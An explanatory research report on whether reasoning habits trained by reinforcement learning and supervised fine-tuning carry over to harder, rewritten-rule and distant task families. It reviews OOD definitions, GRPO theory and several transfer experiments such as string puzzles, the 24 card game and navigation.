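# Testing Whether Trained Reasoning Habits Transfer: Harder, Near and Distant Task Families

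## What is being tested, and what counts as near and far

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Developers often train such a model further to write out its working before it answers, which makes some ways of working more frequent. A reasoning habit is a recurring way of working that this training has strengthened. Training is easiest on problems whose answers a program can check, but people use models for many other tasks, so it matters whether habits learned on checkable problems carry over to those tasks.

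Checking an answer by substitution is a simple case. A model solves 3x + 5 = 20, finds x = 5, and writes out 3 × 5 + 5 = 20 before it answers. Suppose that it rarely did this at first, and does it nearly always after training on some thousands of short equations. Four tests show how far the habit reaches:

- new equations of the same kind, such as 4x + 7 = 31;
- longer equations, such as 4(2x − 3) − 5(x + 1) = 2x + 7;
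- equations in altered notation, for example with the operation written before the numbers: (= (+ (* 4 □) 7) 31);
- a medical or legal question. There is no equation to substitute into, but the model could still go back and ask whether the diagnosis accounts for every symptom, or whether the facts satisfy every element of the offence.

Success on the new short equations is weak evidence about the other three, because the model may have learned only that a line of a certain form usually follows "x = 5", rather than how to check its answers.

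### The comparisons

A task family is a set of problems generated by the same rules and solved by the same kind of procedure, such as short linear equations in one unknown. An in-distribution test uses new problems from the trained task families, with the same difficulty and format as the training problems. It is the control for the other tests, because if the score does not rise here, the training failed and there is no improvement to transfer.

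A difficulty shift stays within the trained task family and makes the items harder, for example with longer inputs or more steps.

Changing the task takes the model out of distribution (OOD), to kinds of problems that were not in the training data. Near-OOD tests keep the trained task but change its wording, rules, representation or output language. Far-OOD tests move to another domain, with different content and often a different form of answer, where the habit could still help. A vocabulary quiz, for example, is far from algebra, but checking answers would hardly improve anyone's score on it, so a lack of improvement there is not evidence against transfer.

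### Training and scoring

In this report, the base model is the model before the training under study, and we measure every gain against it. Many researchers use the term only for a model fresh from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on general text. The wider sense is more useful here because transfer studies often start from a model that someone has already taught to reason.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given solutions. At each position in a solution, the training raises the probability of the piece of text that comes next. If the solutions contain substitution checks, the model learns to write them.

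Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at problems. A program compares the final answer in each attempt with the correct one and rewards the attempt if they match. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the written reasoning before the answer is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this kind of training. For each problem, it samples a group of rollouts and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. It then makes the text of above-average rollouts more probable and the text of below-average rollouts less probable. If two rollouts out of eight are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. (The usual version also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation.) If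 all eight succeed or all eight fail, the differences are zero and the problem doesn't affect the update. When only correct answers are rewarded, GRPO doesn't reward checking directly, so checking becomes more frequent only if the base model sometimes does it and the rollouts that contain it succeed more often.

Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If a model solves a problem one time in five, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@8 is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83, assuming the attempts are independent. A training run can therefore raise pass@1 a good deal while barely changing pass@k, which suggests that the model now produces solutions it could already reach more often.

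How large a gain can be depends on headroom, the distance between the base model's score and a perfect score. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, a study of transfer between programming problems, report each gain both raw and as a share of headroom:

normalised gain = (score after training − base score) / (1 − base score)

A gain of 0.05 closes half the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 when the score starts at 0.90, but only one sixteenth of it when the score starts at 0.20.

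Comparisons between training methods also need a matched budget, meaning the methods are equal in some stated quantity, such as steps, rollouts, compute or score on the trained task.

### Difficulty and distance are two axes

An item can become harder without becoming any less like the training items, and a problem from another field can be very easy. The equation example gives six cells:

| | About as hard as the training items | Harder |
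|---|---|---|
| Trained task family | New short equations (in-distribution) | Long equations (difficulty shift) |
| Trained task, altered | Short equations in the new notation (near-OOD) | Long equations in the new notation |
| Another domain | A short case that turns on one legal rule (far-OOD) | A long case file with conflicting evidence |

If a model fails on the long case file, the habit may not have transferred to law, or the model may be unable to handle any problem of that length. The only way to distinguish these explanations is to compare the result with those in the neighbouring cells.

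Published evaluations do not always keep the axes separate. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) draws its tests from Reasoning Gym, a generator of reasoning puzzles. The "hard OOD" test set contains harder settings of the trained tasks, and the "held-out OOD" set contains task types absent from training, such as counting letters or counting primes. These sets separate the two axes, but the headline OOD score is the geometric mean of the results on both. A model that scores 0.8 on the harder puzzles and 0.2 on the new ones gets 0.4, as does a model with the two results reversed.

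Distance can also bring difficulty along with it. Zhang and colleagues arrange their programming tests in five levels:

- the 64 training problems themselves, solved in Python;
- the same problems, solved in C++;
- the same computations under a new story;
- different problems from the same algorithmic category;
- recent problems with no intended link to the training set.

The five levels were about equally hard for the base model before training, with pass@1 of 0.26, 0.24, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.22 in order of distance. The problems' average human difficulty rating does rise, from 1706 for the first two levels to 1736, 1905 and 2076. Gains are measured against the base model, so its success rate is a better measure of difficulty here than the ratings. With only the ratings, readers couldn't tell whether a gain shrinks because the problems are more distant or because they are harder.

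### Where "near" and "far" come from

The idea of measuring transfer by distance is much older than language models. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, and gave them the true area after each guess. The same people then estimated the areas of other shapes. With one exception, they had improved less on these than on shapes like those they had practised. Thorndike and Woodworth thought that practice on one task probably helps with another only where the two share identical elements. They allowed that a habit could be such an element. For example, someone who has noticed that they tend to guess too low can correct for it on any shape.

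The terms "near transfer" and "far transfer" came into wide use later, and *Promotion of knowledge transfer and retention in year 2 medical students* credits the education researchers Perkins and Salomon with popularising them. *Cognitive Training*, a critique of brain-training research, defines near transfer as transfer between closely related domains, such as from algebra to geometry, and far transfer as transfer between loosely related ones, such as from algebra to Chinese. Nobody has fixed the boundary between the two. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* sorted published results into near and far, but its author knew of no official method for doing so.

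Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed this vagueness for a century of inconclusive argument about whether far transfer occurs. They replaced the single scale with nine dimensions. Three concern what learners carry over, including whether they must recall the skill unprompted. Six concern the context: knowledge domain, physical setting, time, purpose, social setting and modality. They also thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Physical and social setting mean little for a language model, but several of the other dimensions apply directly. Going from equations to a medical question changes the knowledge domain, the purpose and usually the form of the answer. Prompting the model to check its answer makes the test much easier, because the model no longer has to recall the habit unprompted.

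The terms near-OOD and far-OOD come from a different problem in image classification. An OOD detector must identify images that belong to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes tests for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The near-OOD images are photographs of other objects, and the far-OOD images include handwritten digits and textures. *OpenOOD* defines near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in meaning, and far-OOD data as also differing obviously in style.

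*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark's next version, treats near-OOD as equivalent to "hard" and far-OOD as equivalent to "easy", because a photograph of a truck is easier to tell apart from a handwritten digit than from a photograph of a bottle. Transfer normally gets harder, not easier, as tasks become more distant. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, the benchmark groups datasets by how well existing detectors did on them rather than by meaning. Distance defined this way is a measure of difficulty, and a transfer study has to keep the two separate. Text classification shows another difference between detection and transfer. The most distant of the four levels in *OpenAutoNLU* (2026) is computer-generated gibberish, which is a sensible input for a detector but can't test reasoning because it has no right answer.

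OpenOOD v1.5 also formally defines OOD. A test distribution is OOD if, for every δ between 0 and 1, some region holds more than δ of the test distribution's probability and less than any positive amount, however small, of the training distribution's. Practically all the test data then lie where there are practically no training data. Long equations meet this condition if the training set had none of that length, and legal questions meet it equally well. The definition does not distinguish near from far, so anyone who wants degrees of distance has to add another criterion.

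### Where researchers draw the line

Researchers who study reasoning have added different criteria. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) counts a task as OOD if a rule change alone separates it from the training task, in this case an arithmetic card game. The well-known claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises is based on tests of this sort. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classify tasks by whether they share the subject matter of the RL training data. For a model trained on mathematics, school word problems and competition problems are both in-domain, whatever their difficulty, while programming, law and medicine are out-of-domain.

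*Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) has a middle category, in which a model trained on symbolic problems of one reasoning type, such as abduction (inference to the best explanation), is tested on symbolic problems of another type, such as deduction. The model is then tested on realistic material, such as detective puzzles and claims from Twitter. When the training mix includes all the reasoning types, the same symbolic test sets count as in-domain. Whether a benchmark is out-of-domain therefore depends on the training set.

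*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) offers a more systematic vocabulary. It describes each experiment on five axes: its motivation, the type of generalisation, the type of data shift, the source of the shift, and the stage of training or testing where the shift occurs. The paper classifies 619 experiments from 449 papers on natural language processing (NLP), and the journal version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments.

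Their shift types are especially useful for near-OOD tests. In a covariate shift, the distribution of questions, p(x), changes, but the correct answer y to any given question x does not, so p(y|x) stays the same. Longer equations are a covariate shift. In a label shift, p(y|x) changes. If "+" now means multiplication but the prompt doesn't state this, the correct answer to 2 + 3 becomes 6, and a model should not be faulted for answering 5. A changed-rule test is fair only if the prompt states the new rule, which makes the rule part of x and turns the test back into a covariate shift.

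### The unknown pretraining data

All these definitions assume that someone knows what the training data were. Researchers usually know this for the fine-tuning run under study but not for pretraining, because pretraining corpora are enormous and often not public. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for experiments that assume a difference between training and test data without verifying it, and they found that the share of such experiments was growing. In most transfer studies, "out-of-distribution" therefore means only "outside the data of this fine-tuning run". The pretraining data very probably included equations in prefix notation and doctors' notes that reconsider a diagnosis, and may even have included the test items themselves (contamination).

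A domain missing from a model's RL data may still have appeared in its earlier fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues, for example, ran their main training experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that its developer had already trained on reasoning traces from a much larger one.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, consider it intractable to robustly measure any modern model's OOD reasoning on ordinary language tasks, because training distributions are uncertain, no agreed measure gives an item's distance from them, and most tasks can be broken into steps in a vast number of ways. They test on artificial logic circuits instead.

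This seems right for a claim about what a model can do in absolute terms. A claim about what one training run changed is easier to support, because the base model and the trained model share the same pretraining. If pretraining alone taught the model to answer some of the medical questions, both models benefit, and subtracting one score from the other removes that benefit. Hupkes and colleagues note that scores with and without fine-tuning are easy to compare even when the pretraining data are uncontrolled, but that few studies make the comparison.

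The subtraction does not remove every effect of earlier training. The model may have first picked up a habit of checking from medical text, and training on equations may only have made that habit more frequent. The gain on medical questions would be real and just as useful to a user, but it would not show that a habit had transferred from algebra to medicine. To rule this out, researchers have to know everything the model has ever seen, which in practice means training one from scratch on data they generated themselves.

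## What theory and models trained from scratch predict

Training from scratch on generated data removes uncertainty about pretraining, but it limits researchers to very small models and artificial tasks. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 45 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to transform short strings of characters using two operations. Traversal replaces each character with another according to a fixed mapping, and shift moves the first character to the end. Given TSKE3 and the instruction to traverse and then shift, a model should write 4EUOT as its reasoning trace and then EUOT4 as its answer.

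Each model was pretrained on 67 million examples, then trained with SFT on 2,000 and GRPO on 1,000. The researchers chose one problem type as the test type and varied its share of the pretraining data from zero to an equal share with the familiar types. SFT always used familiar problems, while GRPO used familiar problems in some runs and the test type in others. Only an exact match with the correct output counted as a success.

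| What changes | Familiar problems | Test problems | After GRPO, test type absent from pretraining | Largest reported gain, test type in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | 1 or 2 traversals | 3 traversals | 0% | 39 points |
| Input length | 5 or 6 characters | 7 characters | 0% | 21 points |
| Token representation | One alphabet | The same mapping in another alphabet | 0% | 30 points |
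| Composition | Two traversals, or two shifts | One shift, then one traversal | 0% | 6 points |

GRPO produced a small gain for composition because exact match was already 75% with only 2.5% of such problems in pretraining.

Most of these gains came from GRPO on the test type itself. Transfer from familiar problems was much rarer. GRPO on two-step problems raised accuracy on three-step problems if pretraining had included some three-step problems, but GRPO on one-step problems did not. Training on the first alphabet worsened results in the second. When a single foreign character appeared in an otherwise familiar input, the GRPO models did as badly as the models they started from. A larger, 500-million-parameter model also showed no transfer between alphabets.

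The reverse tests used problems easier than the familiar ones. Models pretrained on two- and three-step problems scored 0% on one-step problems, but GRPO on one-step problems raised this by 6 points, even when pretraining had contained none. Ni and colleagues point out that a single step is a component of the longer problems. GRPO can therefore sometimes improve results on problems absent from pretraining, as long as the model has learned their parts. On shorter inputs, the models often produced the right characters but the wrong number of padding symbols after them. GRPO never corrected this, so exact match stayed flat even though the models could do the transformation.

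### Amplifying what the base model can already do

Ni and colleagues also prove a theorem about what GRPO can achieve at best. Its objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the base model. Let Q be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt correctly. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies the weight of every correct response by the same factor, leaves the wrong ones alone, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

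probability correct after training = aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β)

Suppose a is 100. A base probability of 0.1 then becomes 0.92, and 0.9 becomes 0.999. One in a million becomes only about one in ten thousand, and zero stays zero. The gain is largest at Q = (√a − 1)/(a − 1), which here is 1/11, where the probability rises to 10/11. Prompts that the base model nearly always or almost never solves gain less.

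The theorem treats each prompt separately, so it can't show whether training on one prompt helps with another. It also describes an ideal optimum. Most of the string experiments used β = 0.005, which makes the factor a about 10⁸⁷, large enough for the formula to allow an enormous increase from almost any starting point. The zeros more likely occurred because the models never sampled a correct rollout, so GRPO had nothing to reward.

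The same pattern may explain some uneven results in ordinary models. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 31.2 points on a mathematics test and 5.2 on a test about drugs, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 1.4 and 16.7 points on the same tests. Qwen's gains were smaller on datasets whose text it predicted less well, but this comparison covers only four datasets.

### When the steps and the answer come apart

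The failures on new combinations also occur in models trained without RL. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters on similar string puzzles. Their operations were a shift and a substitution that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Exact match was 100% on trained combinations, 0.01% on a new combination of familiar operations, and 0% when an operation was new. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make the length four.

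The researchers scored the written steps (the trace) separately from the final answer, and the two scores could be very different. On one new combination, every trace was right but only 0.01% of the answers were. Because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result, a model trained on one order and tested on the other got every trace wrong but every answer right, so scoring the answers alone would have shown perfect transfer.

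A little fine-tuning quickly fixed the failures, generally even when unseen combinations made up only about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a brittle imitation of patterns in the training data. That is a reasonable reading of the test scores, but the experiment's design may exaggerate the problem. Two operations give only four two-step combinations, and a model can easily fit three of them without learning a general rule for combining operations.

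Their theoretical argument does not settle the matter. They bound the test error as follows:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a strictly out-of-distribution test Δ is 1, so the bound is at least 2B, which is larger than any error that could occur. This is true of every model, including one that generalises perfectly, so the evidence for brittleness comes from the experiments rather than the bound.

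### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, obtained a more hopeful result with models of 100 million parameters. They generated arithmetic word problems and measured difficulty by the number of operations. They pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL using problems from a single range of 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

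On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, RL training on 11- to 14-operation problems raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were in neither the pretraining data nor that RL run, and on which the base model scored close to zero. Training on problems well within the model's range, or far beyond it, did not have this effect. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but sometimes succeeds within many attempts.

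In the string experiments, by contrast, GRPO never produced a first success on deeper problems. Two differences from the arithmetic experiments probably matter. The arithmetic models already solved some of the 11–14 problems within 128 attempts, so RL had successes to reward. They had also seen nine levels of difficulty in pretraining, while the string models had seen two, and nine levels are a much better basis for learning a rule that works at any depth.

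Another experiment changed the story around the arithmetic, for example from a zoo to a school. Pretraining included problems of all lengths in the first setting but only the simplest, two-operation problems in the second. RL then used both settings equally. RL didn't help in the second setting when that setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, but at 1% it helped even on problems with 20 operations. Because the RL data included the second setting, this experiment shows how little pretraining RL can build on, not whether RL in one setting carries over to another.

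The researchers also tried mid-training, an extra round of pretraining-style learning on the 11–14 problems before RL. At equal compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the 15–20 problems. In a separate test, rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 on those problems by 4 to 5 points.

### Choosing a strategy, then carrying it out

None of this explains how training on one problem changes behaviour on a different one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, offer a theory of that. They treat a response as two choices. The model first picks a strategy z from a fixed list, and then produces an answer y with it:

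π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

Here π stands for the model's probabilities and x for the prompt. Each prompt has a set of valid strategies, and the model must pick one and carry it out correctly to succeed.

The model represents each prompt as a list of numbers, its features, which stay fixed during training. The overlap c(x′, xᵢ) measures how far the features of a target prompt x′ point in the same direction as those of training prompt xᵢ. It is their inner product divided by the squared length of the training prompt's features. The transfer theorem then gives the strategy probabilities on the target at time t, up to rescaling:

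π_t(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [π_t(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

The calculation starts with the base model's probability of using the strategy on the target and multiplies it by one factor for each training prompt. That factor is the ratio by which training changed the strategy's probability on that prompt, raised to the power of the overlap. If the overlap is zero, the factor is 1 and the prompt has no effect.

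Suppose a model can solve one training prompt by writing an equation or listing the cases, and a second by writing an equation or working backwards. It carries out valid strategies without mistakes, and training multiplies their weight by 100, as in the earlier example. A target prompt overlaps with each training prompt by 0.5, so each training prompt on which a strategy is valid multiplies that strategy's weight on the target prompt by √100 = 10.

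| Strategy | Valid on prompt 1 | Valid on prompt 2 | Factor on the target | Base probability on the target | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an equation | Yes | Yes | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| List the cases | Yes | No | 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Work backwards | No | Yes | 10 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The chance of picking a valid strategy rises from 0.20 to 0.71 if the target is a puzzle about prices that only an equation can solve, but falls from 0.50 to 0.18 if it is a seating puzzle that only a list of cases can solve. The two targets have the same overlaps and starting probabilities, and differ only in which strategy they need.

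As the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the strategies with the most support, weighted by overlap, take all the probability. If S is the set of these strategies and M the set of valid ones for the target, then:

probability of a valid strategy = π₀(S and M | x′) / π₀(S | x′)

In the example, S contains only the equation, so the price puzzle ends at 1 and the seating puzzle at 0. Suppose instead that the seating puzzle overlaps only with prompt 1. Equations and lists of cases then have equal support, so both remain, in the same 2 to 5 ratio as in the base model. The probability of listing the cases rises from 0.50 to 0.71, so the same training now helps.

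SFT behaves differently in this theory because only the demonstrated strategy gains support on each training prompt, even if others would have worked. Suppose the demonstrations list the cases for prompt 1 and work backwards for prompt 2. With overlaps of 0.5, SFT would eventually eliminate the equation on the target, although it was valid on both training prompts. Cheng and colleagues use this to explain why SFT tends to cause more forgetting than RL.

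### The same mathematics training in two models

To test these ideas, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, for 200 steps with 512 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. The two models moved in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Both improved on two and both declined on four. Some of the scores, in percent:

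| Test | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
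| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The theory allows this, because the two models start with different preferences and features. But the Qwen model also came straight from pretraining, while Gemma's developer had already trained it to follow instructions, so some of Qwen's gains may come from learning to answer in the expected form. Its score on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, rose from 11.8 to 53.6, which is hard to attribute to better mathematical strategies.

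Some drops in score also don't look like lost strategies. On a ToolUse prompt for five facts about axolotls, Qwen made a single correct tool call before training. After training, it made the same call, then simulated further conversation and repeated the call, and the scorer marked the response wrong.

SFT on 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B lowered Gemma's score on all 14 tests outside mathematics. It lowered Qwen's score on ten of them and raised it on four. The researchers suggest that Qwen fared better because solutions from a related model fit its existing tendencies better. SFT also raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 to 63.0, far above the RL result, so the method with the larger gain in mathematics did more damage elsewhere. The exact damage is hard to measure because both SFT models scored 0.0 on one science test, which suggests unusable or cut-off answers rather than a complete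 loss of knowledge.

The researchers compared the strategies Qwen used before and after RL on 240 questions, with 16 responses per question from each version. One language model described the strategy in each response and grouped similar ones, and another checked the groups. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval for the change: −0.78 to −0.38). On one programming question, the 16 responses from before RL used three strategies, including binary search, and all 16 from after RL used binary search.

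They also fitted curves to Qwen's scores up to step 200 and used them to predict the scores up to step 350. The predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning.

### New strategies or reweighted ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new ways to reason or makes it use existing ones more often. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models beat their base models at small k but lose this advantage at large k (as recounted by both Zhang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues). Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve. Supporters of the opposite view cite experiments with prolonged RL training and with artificial tasks that pretraining barely covers, in which pass@k rose even at large k.

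Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same models (scores in percent):

| Test | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| BoxNet (moving boxes to targets) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

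Their theory explains both results without assuming that the model learns new strategies. Pass@1024 depends mostly on questions that the model solves about once in a thousand attempts. If the success rate on a question is 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is 64%. That chance rises to over 99% at a success rate of 0.5% and falls to zero if the model never succeeds. Training that favours common strategies can therefore raise pass@1 while eliminating the rare successes. Pass@1024 can rise a great deal if training makes rare strategies even slightly more common.

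Zhang, Neubig and Yue reconcile the two camps in a similar way. Standard mathematics and programming tests are already well represented in pretraining, so RL mostly makes known solutions to them more reliable. RL increases coverage on problems just beyond what the base model can solve.

The AIME figures are weak evidence for either side. Each AIME set has 30 questions, and Qwen's changes in pass@1024 come from two questions per set, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.5). On the 2024 set, the base model had solved one of those two questions three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. Lucky guesses also matter with this many attempts, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Requiring correct steps as well as a correct answer, as in the arithmetic experiments, removes most of this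 problem.

Individual questions give clearer examples. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of all pairwise differences in a long list. Before training, Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, sometimes by sorting the list first. After RL on mathematics and code, it never solved the problem, because every program it wrote was too slow. On one BoxNet puzzle, Gemma's successes rose from 0 to 749.

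In the second case, zero successes in 1,024 attempts are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.29%, so what looks like a new ability may not be one. Cheng and colleagues also found that 12.7% of Qwen's responses after RL used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Those strategies may not be new either, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 responses in 44% of cases.

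The theory shows that reweighting existing strategies is enough to widen coverage. It can't settle whether real models also acquire new strategies, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies that all have some probability from the start. This distinction matters less in practice than it seems to. A strategy that appears once in a million attempts is useless in practice, and a researcher who calls a strategy new can only report how many base-model attempts failed to show it.

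### How far these results reach

The models trained from scratch are tiny by current standards, and a larger model with varied pretraining may have learned general rules that training on string puzzles doesn't require. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence against this when they fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct on their puzzles and saw similar failures. But they chose puzzles on which these models initially gave random answers, so the test is weak evidence about tasks that resemble the pretraining data.

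The transfer theorem depends on strong assumptions. Its simplest form assumes that the features of any two training prompts are orthogonal, so even two algebra problems have no overlap. The proof extends to linearly independent features, but this still requires at least as many feature dimensions as prompts, or at least 48,000 for the mathematics set. The theory also keeps the features fixed, although real RL training changes how a model represents prompts.

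To predict scores from strategy choice, the theory also assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the target. This assumption excludes an important kind of transfer. A model that learns to check its work may pick the same strategies as before but make fewer mistakes.

Cheng and colleagues do not measure the overlaps in Qwen or Gemma, so they can explain a gain or a loss after the fact but can't yet predict which tasks will improve. A stronger test would estimate the overlaps and each task's required strategies before training, then compare the predictions with the results.

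Finally, the artificial tasks test only near-OOD or difficulty shifts. The largest are a new alphabet, a new combination of operations, or a school setting in place of a zoo. Each puzzle also has a known procedure and a single correct answer, whereas a medical question may allow several lines of reasoning, depend on facts that the model lacks, and have no agreed list of valid strategies to compare them with.

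## Rewritten problems and changed rules

Researchers build near-OOD tests for ordinary language models in two main ways. They change a rule of a game that the model has practised, or they rewrite a problem so that its wording is new but the same solution still works. A model should cope with either change if it has learned a procedure, but not if it has only learned which answers tend to follow a familiar prompt.

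### New values for the face cards

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, ran the best-known experiment with changed rules. Their model received four playing cards and had to write an expression equal to 24, using each card's number exactly once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the test prompt stated the new values.

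With a hand of ace, 3, 6 and king, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24 is a solution under the training values, where the king counts as 10. Under the test values the king counts as 13, so that equation breaks the rules, but (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24 works.

In another task, the model followed written directions through city streets. During training it turned by naming a compass direction, such as northeast, but in the test it had to name a relative direction, such as slightly left. Both tasks had a text version and an image version.

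All the main runs used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and began with some SFT on the task. Chu and colleagues then continued with either more SFT or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older RL algorithm that compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. A program checked each answer and returned an error message if it was wrong. The model could then try again, with up to five attempts per hand of cards and two per navigation step.

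These are the scores under the new rules, in percent, with equal compute for both methods:

| Task | Unit scored | Starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Hands | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | Hands | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | Single steps | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | Single steps | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL raised all four scores and further SFT lowered all four, which is the basis for the slogan that SFT memorises and RL generalises.

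The RL gains were very uneven, though. In text navigation, RL closed more than half of the remaining gap to a perfect score (11.0 of 19.2 points). In the text card game, it closed 4% of the gap (3.5 of 88.5 points), and the model still failed on 85% of hands. In separate runs on the text card game, the score gain from RL under the new values grew with the number of attempts per hand, from 0.5 points with one attempt to 3.0 with five and 6.0 with ten.

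SFT's collapse in navigation may have happened because the model kept using compass words for turns, which could end nearly every episode at the start. An episode ended after two failed attempts at a step, and the example routes in the paper begin with a turn. Moving forward is the same action under both rules, so a model with only this error should still get those steps right, but it might rarely reach them.

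The card test also changes more than a rule. Every test hand contained a face card, so every hand required calculating with a number above 10, and no such numbers appeared in training. In the example prompt that Chu and colleagues print for the test rule, the task description gives the new values, but the output instructions still give face cards a value of 10. This could be an error in the figure, but if the real prompts contained it, the models received contradictory instructions.

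Chu and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and changed the images. Training on black suits with RL raised the score on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while training with SFT lowered it to 13.7%. They also trained models to navigate routes in New York and tested them on 18 routes in nine cities. RL raised the number of routes completed from 3 (16.7%) to 14 (77.8%), while SFT lowered it to 2 (11.1%).

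Without any initial SFT, all the RL runs failed. The model produced long, unstructured responses that earned no useful reward. RL also failed to restore performance under the new rule when it started from a checkpoint with far too much SFT. The comparison is therefore between continuing SFT and switching to RL after a moderate amount of SFT.

To test whether poor data explained the SFT result, Chu and colleagues trained on more varied card-game examples, which included wrong attempts and the program's error messages. The score under the new values still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of SFT rather than from its data. But these examples all used the same card values, so the model could still learn to answer them without using the rule.

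### A rule that never varies in training

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the failure to this gap in the data. If every training prompt contains the same sentence about card values, a model can reproduce every training answer without using that sentence. When the values change, it keeps applying the old ones.

They tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid and can't pull them. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Sokoban, training used the commands up, down, left and right, and the tests renamed them, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4.

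Ordinary SFT on answers alone reproduced the collapse. Accuracy under new rules usually rose briefly and then fell to near zero. This fits the finding in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* that the best OOD score comes from an early SFT checkpoint.

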